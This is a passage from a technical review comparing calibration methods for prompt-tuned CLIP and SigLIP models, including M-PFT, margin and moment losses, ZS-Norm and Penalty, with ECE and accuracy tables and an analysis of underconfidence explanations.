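M-PFT, which Ahamed and colleagues published in October 2026, uses two angles between text features. The first, θ_jk, is the angle between the tuned text features of two trained classes *j* and *k*. The second, θ_j, is the angle between the text feature of class *j* before and after tuning. The angular margin is the difference θ_jk − θ_j, which is large when classes are far apart and tuning has moved them little.

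Two penalties enlarge it. The separation loss takes each class's similarity to its nearest neighbour and averages over the *N* trained classes. The anchoring loss averages the squared drift angles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\max_{k\neq j}\cos(w'_j,w'_k),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\theta_j^2$$

M-PFT gives a weight of 0.4 to the loss that pushes neighbouring classes apart and 1.4 to the anchoring loss. The anchoring loss is close to KgCoOp's penalty. For moderate angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so a weight of 1.4 on θ² is equivalent to a weight of about 2.8 on 1 − cos θ. KgCoOp uses a weight of 8 in Wang and colleagues' formula. M-PFT is therefore roughly KgCoOp with a third of the penalty weight, plus the separation loss.

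The results for CoOp with M-PFT fit this description. Over ten datasets, its looser anchor gives better calibration than KgCoOp on trained classes (an ECE of 2.94 against 6.37) and slightly worse calibration on unseen ones (4.75 against 3.90). KgCoOp is also more accurate on the unseen classes, at 74.07% against 72.68%.

Ahamed and colleagues tested each loss separately with MaPLe:

| Added to cross-entropy | ECE, trained | ECE, unseen | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, unseen |
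|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.29 | 6.18 | 82.41 | 75.64 |
| Separation | 2.49 | 6.80 | 81.74 | 72.06 |
| Anchoring | 3.25 | 4.28 | 82.64 | 75.36 |
| Both | 2.80 | 4.08 | 82.38 | 76.10 |

Nobody has yet forced CoOp's text features apart to see whether confidence on unseen classes rises, and the row for separation is the closest substitute so far. ECE rose by only 0.6 points, while accuracy fell by 3.6. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence fell by about three points. This counts against the view that spreading text features raises confidence, but it does not refute it, because MaPLe also changes the image features and nobody has published the mean confidences. The row does show that pushing trained classes apart can make the model worse at distinguishing unseen ones.

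Anchoring accounts for nearly all of the improvement on unseen classes. Adding separation lowers the unseen-class ECE by only another 0.2 points and mainly helps on the trained classes.

### Results on CLIP and SigLIP

These are average ECEs over nine tuning methods and ten datasets. The zero-shot models are included for comparison.

| Model | CLIP, trained | CLIP, unseen | SigLIP, trained | SigLIP, unseen |
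|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.79 | 4.65 | 4.64 | 3.22 |
| Tuned, no correction | 4.54 | 5.98 | 2.75 | 4.31 |
| Margin and moment losses | 3.73 | 4.21 | 2.63 | 4.30 |
| M-PFT | 3.85 | 3.86 | 2.54 | 3.69 |

On CLIP, M-PFT lowers average ECE on unseen classes below that of the zero-shot model. It also raises average accuracy on those classes from 74.09% to 75.32%, slightly above zero-shot CLIP's 74.92%.

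M-PFT helps less on SigLIP. Tuned models remain worse calibrated than zero-shot SigLIP on unseen classes and slightly less accurate (81.08% against 81.67%). M-PFT lowers CoOp's unseen-class ECE from 6.94 to 4.87, but raises the ECE of KgCoOp, ProGrad and HiCroPL, which were already fairly well calibrated.

M-PFT's lead over the margin and moment losses on CLIP's unseen classes comes mostly from one method, MMRL, where those losses raised the ECE from 3.72 to 6.10 and M-PFT lowered it to 3.47. Averaged over the other eight methods, the two corrections are nearly equal, at 3.98 and 3.91. M-PFT has a clearer lead for CoOp on SigLIP, where the margin and moment losses raised the ECE to 7.35.

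### Two explanations of underconfidence

Ahamed and colleagues attribute underconfidence on trained classes to embedding collapse, in which tuning brings those classes' text features too close together. As shown earlier, close text features limit the top class's lead only very loosely. The angle between two classes' text features would have to be about 1.1 degrees to cap the confidence between them at 88%, which corresponds to a lead of 2 logits.

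The evidence favours Wang and colleagues' explanation that accuracy on trained classes rises faster than confidence. CoOp and KgCoOp both raised mean confidence on these classes, whereas a collapse would more likely lower it. Ahamed and colleagues also acknowledge that class similarity correlates only weakly with ECE on the trained classes.

They cite the separation loss, which lowered MaPLe's trained-class ECE from 3.29 to 2.49, as evidence that the text features had collapsed. But the same drop would also be expected without a collapse if confidence lags behind accuracy, because anything that raises confidence would then lower ECE.

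M-PFT's largest improvement on trained classes, which was for CoOp, is not good evidence for collapse either. More than half of that average gain comes from FGVCAircraft, where M-PFT cut CoOp's ECE from 25.70 to 4.12. CoOp's accuracy there was 35%, so if the original error came from underconfidence alone, its average confidence would have been under 10%. That is hard to believe after training with cross-entropy, so CoOp was more likely overconfident on this dataset.

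### Restoring the range of the logits

An earlier approach acts on the logits rather than the text features. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) identified the wider range of a tuned model's logits as a key source of miscalibration. Its ZS-Norm method rescales the logits during training to the range of zero-shot CLIP's logits. A variant called Penalty instead adds a loss term that penalizes logits outside that range.

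Restoring the range doesn't necessarily restore the confidence. Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives an image logits of 25, 24 and 20, and the tuned model gives 27, 23 and 17. The range has doubled from 5 to 10, so the correction halves all differences. The top class then leads by 2 logits, up from 1 before tuning, and its confidence is 88% instead of 73%.

Sharifdeen and colleagues compared both variants with their own losses. These are the averages for CoOp over 11 datasets:

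| Method | ECE, trained | ECE, unseen | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 6.35 | 12.45 | 81.00 | 68.32 |
| With ZS-Norm | 13.48 | 7.14 | 82.54 | 66.32 |
| With Penalty | 9.27 | 5.20 | 77.68 | 65.59 |
| With margin and moment losses | 2.93 | 4.79 | 82.58 | 69.28 |

Both variants considerably reduce calibration error on unseen classes even though accuracy falls, so they must lower confidence, as intended. But confidence should not be held down on the trained classes. On the trained half of EuroSAT, ZS-Norm had an accuracy of 90.45% and an ECE of 37.04. Fewer than 10% of the predictions were wrong, so overconfidence can explain less than 10 points of the ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. Zero-shot CLIP is right on only 57% of these images, and its level of confidence is too low for a model that is right on 90%.

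Penalty did more damage on EuroSAT, where it cut CoOp's accuracy on trained classes from 90.24% to 47.09%. With MaPLe, neither variant lowered the average ECE on either trained or unseen classes. The KgCoOp results are harder to use because the ZS-Norm row for trained classes repeats the row for unseen classes on every dataset except ImageNet.

Sharifdeen and colleagues, a rival team, ran these tests with new class names, whereas Murugesan and colleagues had studied ZS-Norm under changes in image style. But ZS-Norm did no better when Sharifdeen and colleagues changed the style. It raised MaPLe's average ECE on four ImageNet variants from 3.19 to 5.41. With two models built for tissue images, however, it lowered the average ECE of prompt tuning from 11.12 to 9.00 and raised accuracy by about two points.

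### Choosing between the methods

No published comparison covers all of these methods. Neither of the two 2026 papers tests DOR, although Ahamed and colleagues describe it. The two papers also share many baseline results, so M-PFT's comparison with the margin and moment losses is not an independent check.

Both 2026 methods also used unseen classes to tune their penalty weights. The weights were chosen based on accuracy and ECE on the trained and unseen halves of three datasets, then kept fixed for the other datasets. A user can adopt the published weights but can't repeat the search without labelled images of unseen classes.

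The penalties add work during training but don't slow the tuned model when it classifies images. The added work is small where researchers measured it. The table shows each method's effect on CoOp, relative to CoOp alone in the same study. The figures for M-PFT cover 10 datasets, and those for the other methods cover 11. The two measured training times are for MaPLe.

| Method | What it holds near zero-shot CLIP | ECE, trained | ECE, unseen | Change in accuracy, trained and unseen | Extra cost in training |
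|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOR | Text features of outside nouns | 3.07 → 2.67 | 14.58 → 6.49 | +0.2, +10.3 | A batch of nouns through the text encoder at each step |
| Margin and moment losses | Mean and covariance of the trained text features | 6.35 → 2.93 | 12.45 → 4.79 | +1.6, +1.0 | No measurable increase in time |
| M-PFT | Direction of each trained text feature | 6.82 → 2.94 | 12.63 → 4.75 | +1.4, +3.4 | About 4% more time per batch |
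| ZS-Norm | Range of the logits | 6.35 → 13.48 | 12.45 → 7.14 | +1.5, −2.0 | Zero-shot logits for the training images |
| Penalty | Range of the logits | 6.35 → 9.27 | 12.45 → 5.20 | −3.3, −2.7 | Zero-shot logits for the training images |
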